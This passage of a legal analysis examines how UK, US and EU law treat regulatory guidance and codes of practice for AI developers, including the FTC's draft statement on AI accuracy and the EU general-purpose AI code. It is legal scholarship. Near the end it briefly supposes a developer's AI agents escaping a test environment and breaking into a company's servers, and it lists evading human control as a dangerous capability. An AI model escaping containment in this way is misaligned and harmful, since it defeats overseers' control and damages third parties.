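In UK law, people are also entitled to have a public body decide their case under its published policy, if that policy is lawful, unless there is a good reason to depart from it. Between 2006 and 2008, the Home Office had a published presumption that foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences should be released while it arranged their deportation, but officials followed a secret policy of detaining almost all of them. In *Lumba* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Home Office had falsely imprisoned two of these men.

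The two men received only nominal damages, because the Home Office would have detained them even if it had applied the published policy. An AI developer could likewise be left without a remedy if a regulator ignored its own guidance on safety testing when penalising the developer. A judge would normally have to refuse a remedy if the regulator would very probably have reached the same result by following the guidance.

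A public body can also act unlawfully by following its policy too rigidly. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on metal gas cylinders, but the Board of Trade refused it investment grants for them because they cost about £20 each and the Board's policy excluded any item under £25. In *British Oxygen* (1971), the House of Lords held that the Board could have such a policy as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The Board had considered the company's arguments, so the refusal stood.

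Suppose a future UK regulator announced in guidance that it expected every frontier developer to run a particular hacking test. A developer might propose a different test that it thought more realistic. It would have a right to have the regulator consider the evidence for that test, which is useful when testing methods change quickly, but the regulator could still insist on the original one.

People who think guidance is too weak have narrower grounds for challenging it. In *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), a convicted sex offender challenged guidance on when the police could tell members of the public about someone's record, arguing that it did not do enough to make officers consult the person concerned first. The Supreme Court asked whether the guidance would lead those who followed it to act unlawfully, and decided that it would not. It held that guidance does not have to remove every risk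 of a legal mistake.

Under that test, if the statute required developers to assess every model, a court could strike down guidance saying they need not assess models with freely downloadable weights. It would probably reject a claim that the regulator had recommended too few tests. A campaign group could argue that the recommendations were irrational, but judges are reluctant to second-guess technical choices. The group would also have to bring its claim promptly, and in any event within three months.

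For now, these principles apply to guidance on more general laws. In December 2024, for example, the data protection regulator said that "legitimate interests" was the only available legal basis for training generative AI on personal data collected from the web. If it penalised a developer just for relying on that basis, without first changing its position, *Lumba* would support the developer's challenge to the penalty.

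### American law on guidance

A US agency must normally publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the important ones before creating new legal duties. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts general statements of policy from this process, as the think tank TechFreedom (2026) pointed out in a letter to the FTC. The Act also exempts interpretive rules, in which an agency explains how it reads existing law. These exemptions let agencies publish guidance quickly, on the understanding that it does not bind anyone.

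In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an agency can change its interpretive guidance without inviting public comments, because it does not need them to issue the guidance in the first place. The Department of Labor had advised in 2006 that typical mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, then took the opposite view in 2010 without inviting comments, and the lenders' association sued. The Court also stressed that interpretive rules do not have the force of law.

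American courts can object when guidance binds the agency that issued it, whereas European courts are more likely to require the agency to follow its guidance. The Food and Drug Administration once set "action levels" for a natural poison in corn, below which it would not normally prosecute. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court found that the agency had treated the levels as binding on itself, which made them a rule that it should have put out for public comment.

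Companies still have some protection when an agency suddenly changes its position. The agency has to acknowledge the change, give reasons for it, and give fair notice before it punishes anyone. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's sanctions against the broadcasters Fox and ABC because the commission had tightened its policy on brief indecency only after the broadcasts. A developer that relied on an agency's guidance would have a similar defence against a penalty, but it would find it much harder to stop the agency changing the guidance for the future.

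To challenge guidance directly, a company must usually show that the guidance is "final agency action". The test comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which ranchers and irrigation districts objected to an official opinion that reservoirs needed minimum water levels to protect two species of fish. The Supreme Court asked whether the agency had made its final decision, and whether the action determined rights or obligations or had legal consequences. The opinion met both conditions. Another federal agency risked penalties for harming the fish if it ignored the opinion, even though the opinion was formally only advice.

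Lower courts have sometimes looked beyond an agency's description of its guidance. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), power companies challenged a document in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out when state authorities should demand more pollution monitoring in permits. The document ended with a standard disclaimer that it was only guidance, but the EPA and its field staff treated it as binding, so state authorities and companies had to follow it in practice. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., therefore set it aside and held that the EPA should have made a rule instead.

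An agency's view of what a statute means has carried less weight in court since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). The Supreme Court overruled the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges must now decide the best reading themselves. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), they can still find an agency's view persuasive, depending on how thorough, consistent and well reasoned it is.

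### The FTC's proposal on altered AI outputs

President Trump's December 2025 executive order gave the FTC until 11 March 2026 to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI companies to alter "truthful outputs". The FTC published a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 1 July and accepted comments until 31 July. At the end of August, the date of the latest public record, the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date.

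In its proposed policy statement, the FTC argues that companies' marketing has led consumers to expect AI systems to try to give the best answer they can. A company that secretly trains a model to pursue some other aim may therefore be deceiving people under Section 5. The draft's main example is a developer that distorts factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). Ordinary mistakes caused by technical limits do not count as deception. Companies can avoid liability by disclosing the other aim, but Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, notes that they would have to do so repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously.

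The FTC applies this theory to a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. Suppose a developer adjusts a recruitment model to avoid liability under that law for discriminatory results. If the adjustment changes the model's recommendations and the developer does not tell its customers, the FTC would say that the developer has deceived them and that obeying state law is no defence. The FTC (2026) also argues that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's "to the extent it conflicts" with the federal scheme.

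### Whether the proposal would bind developers

Even a final policy statement would not create a new duty for developers. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) describes such statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. To win a case, the FTC would have to prove a misleading representation or omission under Section 5. Showing that a developer had departed from the statement would not be enough.

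The FTC could find it difficult to prove the implied promise alleged in its draft policy statement. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, supports applying Section 5 to AI but criticises much of the draft. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) objects that the FTC infers one promise by the whole industry from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner". Under its own 1983 policy on deception, the FTC often needs evidence, such as consumer surveys, that people understood an implied claim in the way it alleges. The draft cites a figure that more than 90% of users do not check AI answers. Sayyed points out that this may show that people rely on the answers, but it does not show what they believe about how companies train models.

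The most important part of the draft for AI safety may be a footnote that exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. The exemptions matter because a model that refuses to help with hacking also fails to do what its user asked. Sayyed thinks they may be sensible policy but do not follow from the FTC's theory, since an undisclosed safety refusal frustrates the user just as an undisclosed political aim does. If the exemptions rest only on the FTC's current preferences, a later commission could remove them. A developer that wanted more durable protection could tell its customers plainly what its models will refuse to do.

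The public consultation could give the final statement somewhat more weight in court. TechFreedom cited a 2010 case in which a federal appeals court gave the FTC's interpretations of a statute considerable respect, partly because the agency had invited public comments when it didn't have to. After *Loper Bright*, a court would treat such consultation as a reason to find the FTC persuasive, but not to defer to it. The FTC would also need good answers to its critics. Its earlier statements on unfairness and deception summarised decided cases, but TechFreedom found in March that none of the 13 AI consumer protection cases on the FTC's website appeared to have reached a decision on the merits.

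Asking for comments would not turn the statement into a binding rule. Congress set a more demanding procedure, with advance notice, informal hearings and judicial review, for FTC rules that define deceptive practices. Sayyed argues that the FTC must use that procedure to impose obligations on the whole industry.

### Whether it would override state law

The federal Constitution makes valid federal law override conflicting state law, but the conflict has to come from the federal law itself. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, argued that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law overridden. The FTC can put its view to a court, but Colorado does not have to stop enforcing its law just because the FTC thinks there is a conflict.

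There may also be no conflict between state and federal law. Federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. Sayyed argues that a developer could adjust its recruitment model to satisfy Colorado and tell customers that it had done so. In its own draft, the FTC accepts that adequate disclosure changes what consumers expect, so it is hard to argue that a developer cannot obey both laws. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could argue obstruction instead, because Colorado's law pressures developers to make changes that are difficult to disclose fully. A court would then have to find that Congress meant Section 5 to remove such pressure, and the FTC Act has existed alongside state consumer laws for decades.

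In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave little weight to an agency's claim that federal law overrode state law. Diana Levine had lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and a jury found that the manufacturer had given inadequate warnings. The Food and Drug Administration had announced that its approval of a drug's label overrode such lawsuits. The Court disagreed, partly because the agency had not given states a chance to comment on that view. The comparison with the FTC is not exact, because the FTC has let states comment, but nearly half of them said it was wrong.

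The dispute may not need to be resolved soon. Colorado's revised law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. But in April a federal judge ordered the state not to enforce the original law or any amended version until the state had finished making rules and the judge had ruled on xAI's constitutional challenge, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

The FTC's theory applies less well to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, because those laws do not prescribe how a model should answer a user's question. A developer's safety framework may well include safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. But the developer chose those safeguards and has to publish them, so the claim that it is secretly distorting its product would be weak.

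### Who could challenge it, and when

Nobody could successfully challenge the draft as it stood in August. The FTC had not finished deciding, so the draft failed the first part of the *Bennett* test.

If the FTC adopts the policy statement, developers who want to challenge it in court will have to show that it has legal consequences. The FTC would reply that any consequences would come from a later enforcement case. *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980) supports that reply. The Supreme Court held that an oil company could not challenge in court the FTC's decision to issue a formal complaint against it, because the complaint only began the process. A policy statement that the FTC has not yet enforced is even further from a final decision.

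Developers would have a stronger argument under *Appalachian Power* if the FTC's staff treated the statement as binding. A developer might show, for example, that investigators demanded a persistent on-screen disclosure from every company and refused to consider whether a particular company's customers had been misled. Without such evidence, a developer would probably have to wait for the FTC to bring a case against it and then defend itself.

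A state might find the guidance easier to challenge. In *Texas v. EEOC* (2019), a federal appeals court let Texas challenge federal guidance suggesting that employers who refused to hire anyone with a felony conviction could be liable for discrimination. The court held that the guidance was final agency action because it bound the agency's staff and offered safe harbours to employers. It also held that the guidance was unlawful because Congress had not given the agency power to make substantive rules on the subject. Texas could sue largely because it was an employer with such hiring bans. Colorado does not sell AI models, so it would need to show a different injury, such as companies refusing to obey its law because of the FTC's statement.

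Developers may comply long before any of these cases could be decided. TechFreedom quotes the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, as recognising that companies sometimes feel they have no choice but to follow a policy statement. In 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, similarly called a statement on franchise contracts "an attempt to announce de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement".

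The digital rights group EFF (2026) warned that the new draft is vague enough to let officials put informal pressure on AI developers. A developer that changed its model after a private call from the FTC would have no final decision to challenge under *Bennett*. It could still bring a First Amendment claim like the one in *Vullo* if it had evidence of a threat.

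## Codes of practice under UK statutes

Unlike ordinary guidance, a statutory code of practice can affect both a company's and the regulator's position in court. Its legal effect depends on the wording of the parent Act, so codes with similar titles can have quite different effects.

### Four wordings and who has to prove what

In the earlier example, an Act requires frontier developers to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm. Suppose a developer releases a model without running the hacking test that the code under the Act recommends.

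Parliament could model the legal effect of a code for frontier AI developers on any of four existing Acts. Section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers codes from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The Road Traffic Act 1988 covers the Highway Code. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 covers codes that the Health and Safety Executive approves for hazards such as asbestos, and section 49 of the Online Safety Act 2023 covers codes that the communications regulator, Ofcom, writes for online platforms. Under all four Acts, failing to follow a code is not in itself an offence.

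| Act | Operative words | Who has to prove what after the skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Act | A court "must take into account" any relevant provision of the code | The regulator must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable steps, and the court has to consider the code |
| Road Traffic Act | Any party can rely on a breach "as tending to establish or negative any liability" | The prosecutor or injured person must still prove liability, but can use the skipped test as evidence |
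| Health and Safety at Work Act | In a criminal case, the matter is "taken as proved unless the court is satisfied" that the defendant complied another way | The prosecutor must prove that the developer skipped a relevant test; the developer must then prove that it met the duty another way |
| Online Safety Act | A company that takes the recommended measures is "treated as complying" | The regulator must prove a breach of the duty, but the developer has lost the protection it would have had by running the test |

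The Data Protection Act requires the court, not the company, to take relevant provisions of a code into account. A judge who ignored one would make a legal error, and the losing side could appeal, but a judge could lawfully consider the recommended test and decide that the developer's other precautions were good enough. The ICO must also take its codes into account when it uses its powers. Both duties apply only to provisions in force at the relevant time, so a court would not have to judge a March release by a test that the regulator added in June.

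The Highway Code wording is weaker than the Data Protection Act's in one respect, because a court has to deal with a breach only if one of the parties raises it. However, under it a breach can point towards liability, whereas the Data Protection Act leaves the court to decide what a breach shows. The breach can also count against the person who is suing. If a code set out how hospitals should secure their networks against AI-assisted attacks, a developer sued by a hospital could rely on the hospital's failure to follow it.

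Even a clear departure from the Highway Code may not settle who was at fault. In *Lac and others v Clayton* (2009), a driver came over the brow of a flyover and hit three men who had stayed near their damaged car. The driver argued that the men were partly to blame because the Code advised moving somewhere safer. The trial judge rejected this, partly because it was unclear how they could have followed that advice on a flyover, and the Court of Appeal let the decision stand. A developer might similarly argue that a test written for chatbots made little sense for a model that controls laboratory equipment.

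The health and safety wording is the riskiest for a developer that skips the test, because the developer must then show that it probably met the duty another way. Suppose it ran its own simulated attacks instead, and the jury could not decide whether these were good enough. The jury would have to acquit under ordinary criminal rules, but under the 1974 Act's wording it would have to treat the failure to meet the duty as proved.

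One reason to put the burden of proof on the developer in a criminal case is that it has the test records and knows why it chose one method over another. In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that a similar reversal elsewhere in the 1974 Act breached the presumption of innocence. The rule on codes applies only in criminal cases, and only to the matter that the code provision concerns. A hospital suing for damages could use the skipped test as evidence but would still have to prove its whole case.

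The Online Safety Act's wording makes the biggest difference to a developer that follows the code. If the developer ran the test and took any other measures the code recommended for the same duty, the regulator could not win by calling experts to show the test was poor. Section 49 makes no exception for measures that prove inadequate, so the regulator would have to amend the code before it could demand anything better. In *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, Ofcom compares its codes to a "safe harbour" for companies that implement all the applicable measures.

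Platforms can also meet their duties in other ways if they keep a record of what they did, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *Online safety* (2025). Ofcom must then consider whether these measures cover all relevant parts of the service and, where appropriate, protect users' privacy and freedom of expression. If the case reaches court, the judge must take the code into account, as under the Data Protection Act. An Ofcom code can therefore protect companies that follow it and be used as evidence against those that don't.

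Parliament can delay a duty until a code of practice on it is in force. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, many of the platforms' duties began only when Ofcom's first code on each duty came into force. If a frontier AI Act worked the same way, developers would have no duty to take reasonable steps while the regulator was still drafting the code and consulting on it.

### The "cogent reasons" test in *Munjaz*

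Some Acts provide for a code without stating its legal effect, so the courts must decide it. The Mental Health Act 1983 required the health secretary to prepare a code of practice for hospitals but did not expressly require hospitals to follow it. The code recommended that a doctor review any patient in seclusion (supervised confinement alone in a room) every four hours. Ashworth, a high-security hospital, adopted a policy that required only three medical reviews a week from the eighth day of seclusion, alongside frequent checks by nurses.

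Colonel Munjaz, a patient whom the hospital had once secluded for 18 days, argued that this policy was unlawful. In *R (Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005), the House of Lords ruled against him by three to two. Lord Bingham described the code as "guidance and not instruction", but held that a hospital should depart from it "only if it has cogent reasons for doing so". A court should examine those reasons more closely the more important and sensitive the subject is.

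Ashworth's managers had reasons of this kind. The health secretary had written the code for mental hospitals in general, and it did not address the special problems of high-security hospitals or of patients secluded for more than a few days. In the hospital's experience, such patients' conditions did not change rapidly, and relying on an apparent improvement too soon was unsafe. Other experts strongly disagreed, but Lord Bingham said courts should not settle debatable questions of professional practice.

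The Court of Appeal had been stricter, allowing a hospital to depart from the code for an individual patient or a well-defined group but not as a general policy. Lord Steyn agreed with the Court of Appeal, but Lord Bingham thought its view gave the code more weight than Parliament had intended and took away the judgement Parliament had left to local managers. Foster, a former head of the legal unit at the mental health charity Mind, pointed out in *One Code to rule them all, one code to bind them* that the case was therefore about the status of the whole code, not just its rules on seclusion.

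The duty in *Munjaz* to have cogent reasons for departing from a code fell on an NHS trust, a public authority that used statutory powers to detain people. Judicial review does not normally extend to a private company's decision to release a model, so a campaign group could not use it to demand a frontier developer's reasons for skipping a test that a code recommended. The legal consequences of skipping the test would depend on the parent Act and on the developer's existing duties.

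Parliament could similarly require developers to have regard to a code and publish their reasons for any departure. A developer with a better test than the code's could then use it without waiting for the regulator to revise the code, but someone would need enough technical knowledge to judge the developer's reasons. In *Munjaz*, the hospital produced detailed statements from several senior clinicians, and a large AI company could probably produce equally impressive evidence for a test that was worse than the code's.

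If Parliament required ministers to issue a code on how a regulator should use its powers, a developer could also rely on the "cogent reasons" test against a regulator that departed from the code.

### Challenging a code in court

A developer that objects to a code, or a campaign group that finds it too weak, can seek judicial review of the regulator's decision to issue it. Failure to consult properly is often the most promising ground, because a court can rule on it without deciding which safety test is best.

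The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to consult a long list of people when it prepares a code, including representatives of platforms, users, children and people who have suffered relevant harm, as well as experts in human rights and emerging technology. The Data Protection Act 2018 gives the Information Commissioner more choice. Before preparing a data-sharing code, for example, the Commissioner must consult the secretary of state but need only consult those other listed groups that the Commissioner considers appropriate. A group left out of the consultation would therefore have a stronger claim under the Online Safety Act.

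A consultation can be unfair even if the regulator consults everyone it is required to. In *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a London council's consultation on reducing help with council tax was unlawful because the council had not properly explained that it could make up its lost funding in other ways. An AI regulator might face a similar claim if it asked for comments on one hacking test without mentioning the alternatives it had rejected.

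A court can also strike down a code that goes beyond the regulator's legal powers. Ofcom's online safety codes recommend ways to comply with duties in the Act, so Ofcom could not use one to make developers obtain a licence before training a model. A court can strike down a code even if Parliament has approved it. In *R (Javed) v Home Secretary* (2001), the Court of Appeal ruled against an order that treated Pakistan as generally safe for asylum purposes, although both Houses had approved it.

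It is harder to persuade a court that a code is irrational. The Online Safety Act places extra duties on platforms above thresholds that ministers set in regulations. The charity that runs Wikipedia challenged those regulations, fearing that they would cover Wikipedia although ministers had designed them for large social media companies. The High Court dismissed the claim in August 2025, but warned that the government and Ofcom did not have permission to impose rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia's work. The case concerned regulations rather than an Ofcom code, but a developer that thought a testing threshold caught the wrong models would face much the same difficulty.

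Companies may find it easier to challenge how a regulator has applied a code. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code, which has a separate statutory basis, restricted the use of politicians as newsreaders in news programmes. Ofcom found that GB News had broken this rule when Jacob Rees-Mogg, then an MP, read out news during his current affairs show. In 2025 the High Court overturned two such findings because Ofcom had misread its own rule, which applied only to news programmes. A developer could bring a similar challenge if a regulator interpreted "new model" to include a minor update. However, the regulator might then change the code, as Ofcom proposed to do after the GB News judgment.

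The duties that give claimants these arguments also slow regulators down. Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it has to consult on its policies, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and listen to companies' objections, according to Graham Smith's *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026). A regulator that skipped some of this work to keep up with new AI models could lose much more time than it saved if a court made it start again.

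### Data protection codes and the planned AI code

Two kinds of statutory code affect AI developers in the UK most directly, though Parliament designed neither for frontier safety. The ICO's codes on data sharing and children's data can already apply to a developer that handles personal data. For example, a company whose chatbot attracts children may have to explain to the ICO any departure from the Children's Code. The ICO is also preparing a code on AI.

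Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI, as Arnold & Porter explains in *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). It will cover the use of personal data to develop and operate AI, automated decisions about people, and the protection of children's data. An independent panel will consider the draft, but the regulations exclude national security from the panel's remit.

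The code will not create new duties, but if it has the same statutory weight as the Children's Code, courts and the ICO will have to take it into account when they apply existing data protection law. Breaking that law can lead to a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two descriptions of the code that seem to conflict are therefore both partly right. The minister responsible, Ian Murray, told a parliamentary committee in April that it would provide non-binding guidance, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). Arnold & Porter expect it to have the same weight as the Children's Code, which they distinguish sharply from non-binding guidance.

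The code could matter more than the "take into account" wording suggests, because UK data protection law already requires companies to be able to show that they comply with its main principles. A developer that ignored the code's advice on removing personal details from training data would need other evidence that it had handled the data properly. The ICO could use the code to decide what evidence to request.

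The ICO had not published the code by late 2026, and Arnold & Porter do not expect it to take effect until 2027. In May, the ICO listed the code among its priorities for 2026/27 (ICO, 2026). It also consulted on guidance about automated decisions between 31 March and 29 May (ICO, 2026). That guidance may indicate what the code will contain, but it does not have the same effect in court as a statutory code.

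A new Information Commission with a board is replacing the ICO, and the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, resigned in June, as Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues explain in *The ICO at a turning point*. They count eight fines for breaches of the main data protection rules in 2025/26, when the ICO received 76,743 data protection complaints. The ICO prefers to change companies' behaviour without formal action, and complaints are a poor measure of how many cases deserved a fine. Still, developers that depart from the new code seem much more likely to receive questions or advice than a penalty.

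### Online safety codes and chatbots

The Online Safety Act applies to search engines and to services on which users share content (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing). The Act's duties on illegal content have been in force since March 2025. These duties depend on how a service works, not on how capable its AI model is, so the Act can cover one product but not another that uses the same model.

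A chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share its answers with each other may already be covered. A standalone chatbot that does neither may not be, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). When Ofcom investigated the social network X over sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok, it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

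The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives the government power to close this gap. On 8 December, DCMS began a consultation on which AI services to cover and what to require of them. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and agents that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Until they take effect, the provider of a standalone chatbot outside the Online Safety Act has no online safety duties for that chatbot, so Ofcom's codes do not apply to it.

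Ofcom is also strengthening its existing codes. On 16 November, in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), it announced that sites and apps "must" introduce more robust measures against this material. Section 49 still allows a platform to meet its duties in another way, despite the word "must". In practice, though, a platform would need a good explanation for rejecting a measure that Ofcom had just recommended on such a serious subject.

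If the government brings more chatbots into the Online Safety Act, providers will have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom could fine providers that fail to do so up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A credible assessment would probably require providers to test their models, but for outputs such as child sexual abuse images rather than for the ability to break into a power company's network.

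### What the UK codes leave out

The closest UK document to frontier security is the government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025. It advises developers on protecting AI systems from attack, including through security testing, but it is voluntary, and no parent Act gives it special effect in court. It also mainly covers attacks on AI systems, whereas the hacking test in the earlier example is meant to show whether a model could attack someone else.

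No UK statutory code requires a developer to test a frontier model before release for dangerous abilities such as hacking, developing biological weapons or evading human control. The codes also do not set a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, or explain how to contain a model during a dangerous test. The planned ICO code cannot fill these gaps because it is limited to personal data and automated decisions. If a developer's agents escaped from a test and broke into a British company's servers, the ICO's codes might be relevant to any personal data they took, but would not help a court decide whether the developer should have run the test on a machine with internet access.

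## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code) covers much of what the UK codes omit, including tests for dangerous abilities. Thirteen independent experts wrote it at the invitation of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act whether or not they sign. Signing mainly affects how a company proves that it has complied.

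The code contains 12 commitments in three chapters, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency and Copyright chapters set out ways to meet Article 53, which covers all providers. The Safety and Security chapter does the same for Article 55, which covers only providers of models with systemic risk.

Much of the code turns general duties into specific ones. Under Article 55, for example, a provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting within five days gives a signatory good evidence that it met the statutory duty. A signatory that takes eight days has broken its commitment, but the Commission could fine it for reporting late only after finding that eight days was an undue delay.

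### What a signature does

Articles 53 and 55 let a provider rely on the code to "demonstrate compliance", but following it is not conclusive proof. Suppose a signatory runs every evaluation in the Safety and Security chapter and releases a model, which the Commission's testers then use to break into a simulated power network. The company can present its evaluation records as evidence that it assessed and reduced the risk, but the Commission can still find its safeguards inadequate. Ofcom could not make that finding against a platform that had taken all the measures in an online safety code, because the UK Act treats that platform as complying.

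The signatory would still have a good defence against a fine. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it would struggle to call a signatory negligent for following a code it had itself found adequate.

Signing also affects what the Commission investigates. For signatories, the Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to "focus its enforcement on monitoring their adherence to the code". Signatories therefore know roughly which documents officials will ask for. They could also hold the Commission to this promise to some extent under EU case law on published guidance.

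The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to take a signatory's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount of a fine. The Commission has described this as a possible reason to reduce a fine, but Article 101 does not guarantee a reduction, and a company that signed a commitment and then ignored it would probably not get one.

Article 101 of the AI Act lists four grounds for a fine: breaching the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to take measures that the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model. Breaking the code is not in itself a ground, so the Commission would have to show that a broken commitment also met one of these four.

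A company can withdraw its signature at any time, as the European Commission confirms in its guidance on signing. A former signatory must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 and show its compliance another way.

### What non-signatories must show

Companies that do not follow the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission expects them to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. They can do this with a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with each measure in the code. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

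All providers, whether or not they sign the code of practice, must publish a summary of their training data using a template that the AI Office wrote separately from the code.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. The Act applies to any of them that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

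Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He might be right that some measures go beyond the Act. The Commission assessed the code as adequate, meaning that following it is a suitable way to comply, but it did not decide that every measure was necessary, so Meta can lawfully omit any measure that Article 55 does not require.

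Although Meta rejected the code, the code could still raise the standard that Meta has to meet. Meta would have to explain to the Commission, which endorsed the code, why it had omitted any of the code's measures. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art". If Meta used its own test of a model's hacking ability and the Commission thought it too easy, officials could cite the code as evidence of the state of the art, along with the fact that most of Meta's large American rivals had signed it.

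The Commission cannot enforce these duties until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This delay applies to the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024 and trained with about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Models that Meta put on the market after the August 2025 deadline do not get this extra time.

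### What counts as an approved code

The rule on alternative means of compliance refers to companies that do not follow an "approved" code. During the GPAI Code's first year, it was unclear whether anyone had approved the Code.

The original Article 56(6), reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, required the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to assess whether the code adequately covered Articles 53 and 55. It separately allowed the Commission to "approve" the code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU through an implementing act, a legal measure that national representatives vote on.

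The word "approve" appeared only in the second procedure, and the Commission suggested in an early answer to questions about the code that an implementing act was necessary. But in its July 2025 guidelines, it said that a positive adequacy assessment was enough. The Commission and the Board published their assessments on 1 August 2025, and no implementing act followed. If one was necessary, signatories had gained no legal advantage over Meta.

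The Commission's later reading was more convincing. If the code had no effect without an implementing act, the adequacy assessment would have achieved very little. EU data protection law also treats approving a code and giving it general validity as separate steps.

It was even less clear what general validity would have added, because the Act did not give a generally valid code any different legal effect. General validity might have changed almost nothing, or it could have made the code the only acceptable way for signatories and non-signatories to demonstrate compliance. In the second case, Meta would have had to follow a code it had refused to sign, including any measures that went further than the Act.

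The EU has since removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. Regulation 2026/1744, which is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced Article 56(6) on 27 July 2026. The Commission now assesses codes itself, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". The amendment did not change Articles 53 and 55, so they still use the word "approved", but it can now hardly mean anything except "assessed as adequate".

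The Commission had already taken that approach with a second code under the Act, on labelling AI-generated content. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content*, the Commission and the Board found that code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026.

A company could still argue that the 2025 assessment of the GPAI Code does not count under the new procedure. The argument would probably fail, because the Commission assessed the Code at the time and the Board agreed with the assessment. The dispute over the first year is also unlikely to matter much in practice, since the Commission could not fine providers until six days after the amendment took effect.

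The Commission can still bind companies that reject the code, such as Meta, by adopting "common rules" for Articles 53 and 55 through an implementing act. It would first have to decide that the code, which it has endorsed, is inadequate.

### Whether a company can sign only one chapter

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission accepted this and said that xAI would have to demonstrate compliance with its transparency and copyright duties in other ways.

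The AI Act does not clearly allow a provider to sign only the Safety and Security chapter, as xAI did. Article 56(7) lets providers of models without systemic risk limit their adherence to the duties in Article 53, which in practice means signing only the Transparency and Copyright chapters. A strict reader could argue that by allowing this kind of partial signature, lawmakers excluded all others. The form that companies sign also commits them to "the Code", as if it were a single document.

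The Commission's approach makes more practical sense. Different experts wrote the three chapters, the Commission published them as separate documents, and each covers different legal duties. xAI's safety test records are equally useful as evidence under Article 55 whether or not it has also committed to the copyright chapter.

xAI's choice has a cost if, for example, publishers complain that it trained a model on articles they had reserved from such use. The company could not rely on the copyright chapter to show that it had an adequate policy, and would have to explain its policy from scratch. In a case about hacking tests, it would have the same advantages as OpenAI or Google.

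The same approach would let a developer sign the two less demanding chapters and leave out the safety chapter, which covers severe risks. The developer would still have to comply with Article 55, but the AI Office would lack the reports that the safety chapter requires and would have to work out in other ways how the developer complied.

This question seems unlikely to reach court, because xAI benefits from the Commission's interpretation and a rival would struggle to show harm from xAI's partial signature.

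### The Commission's powers since August 2026

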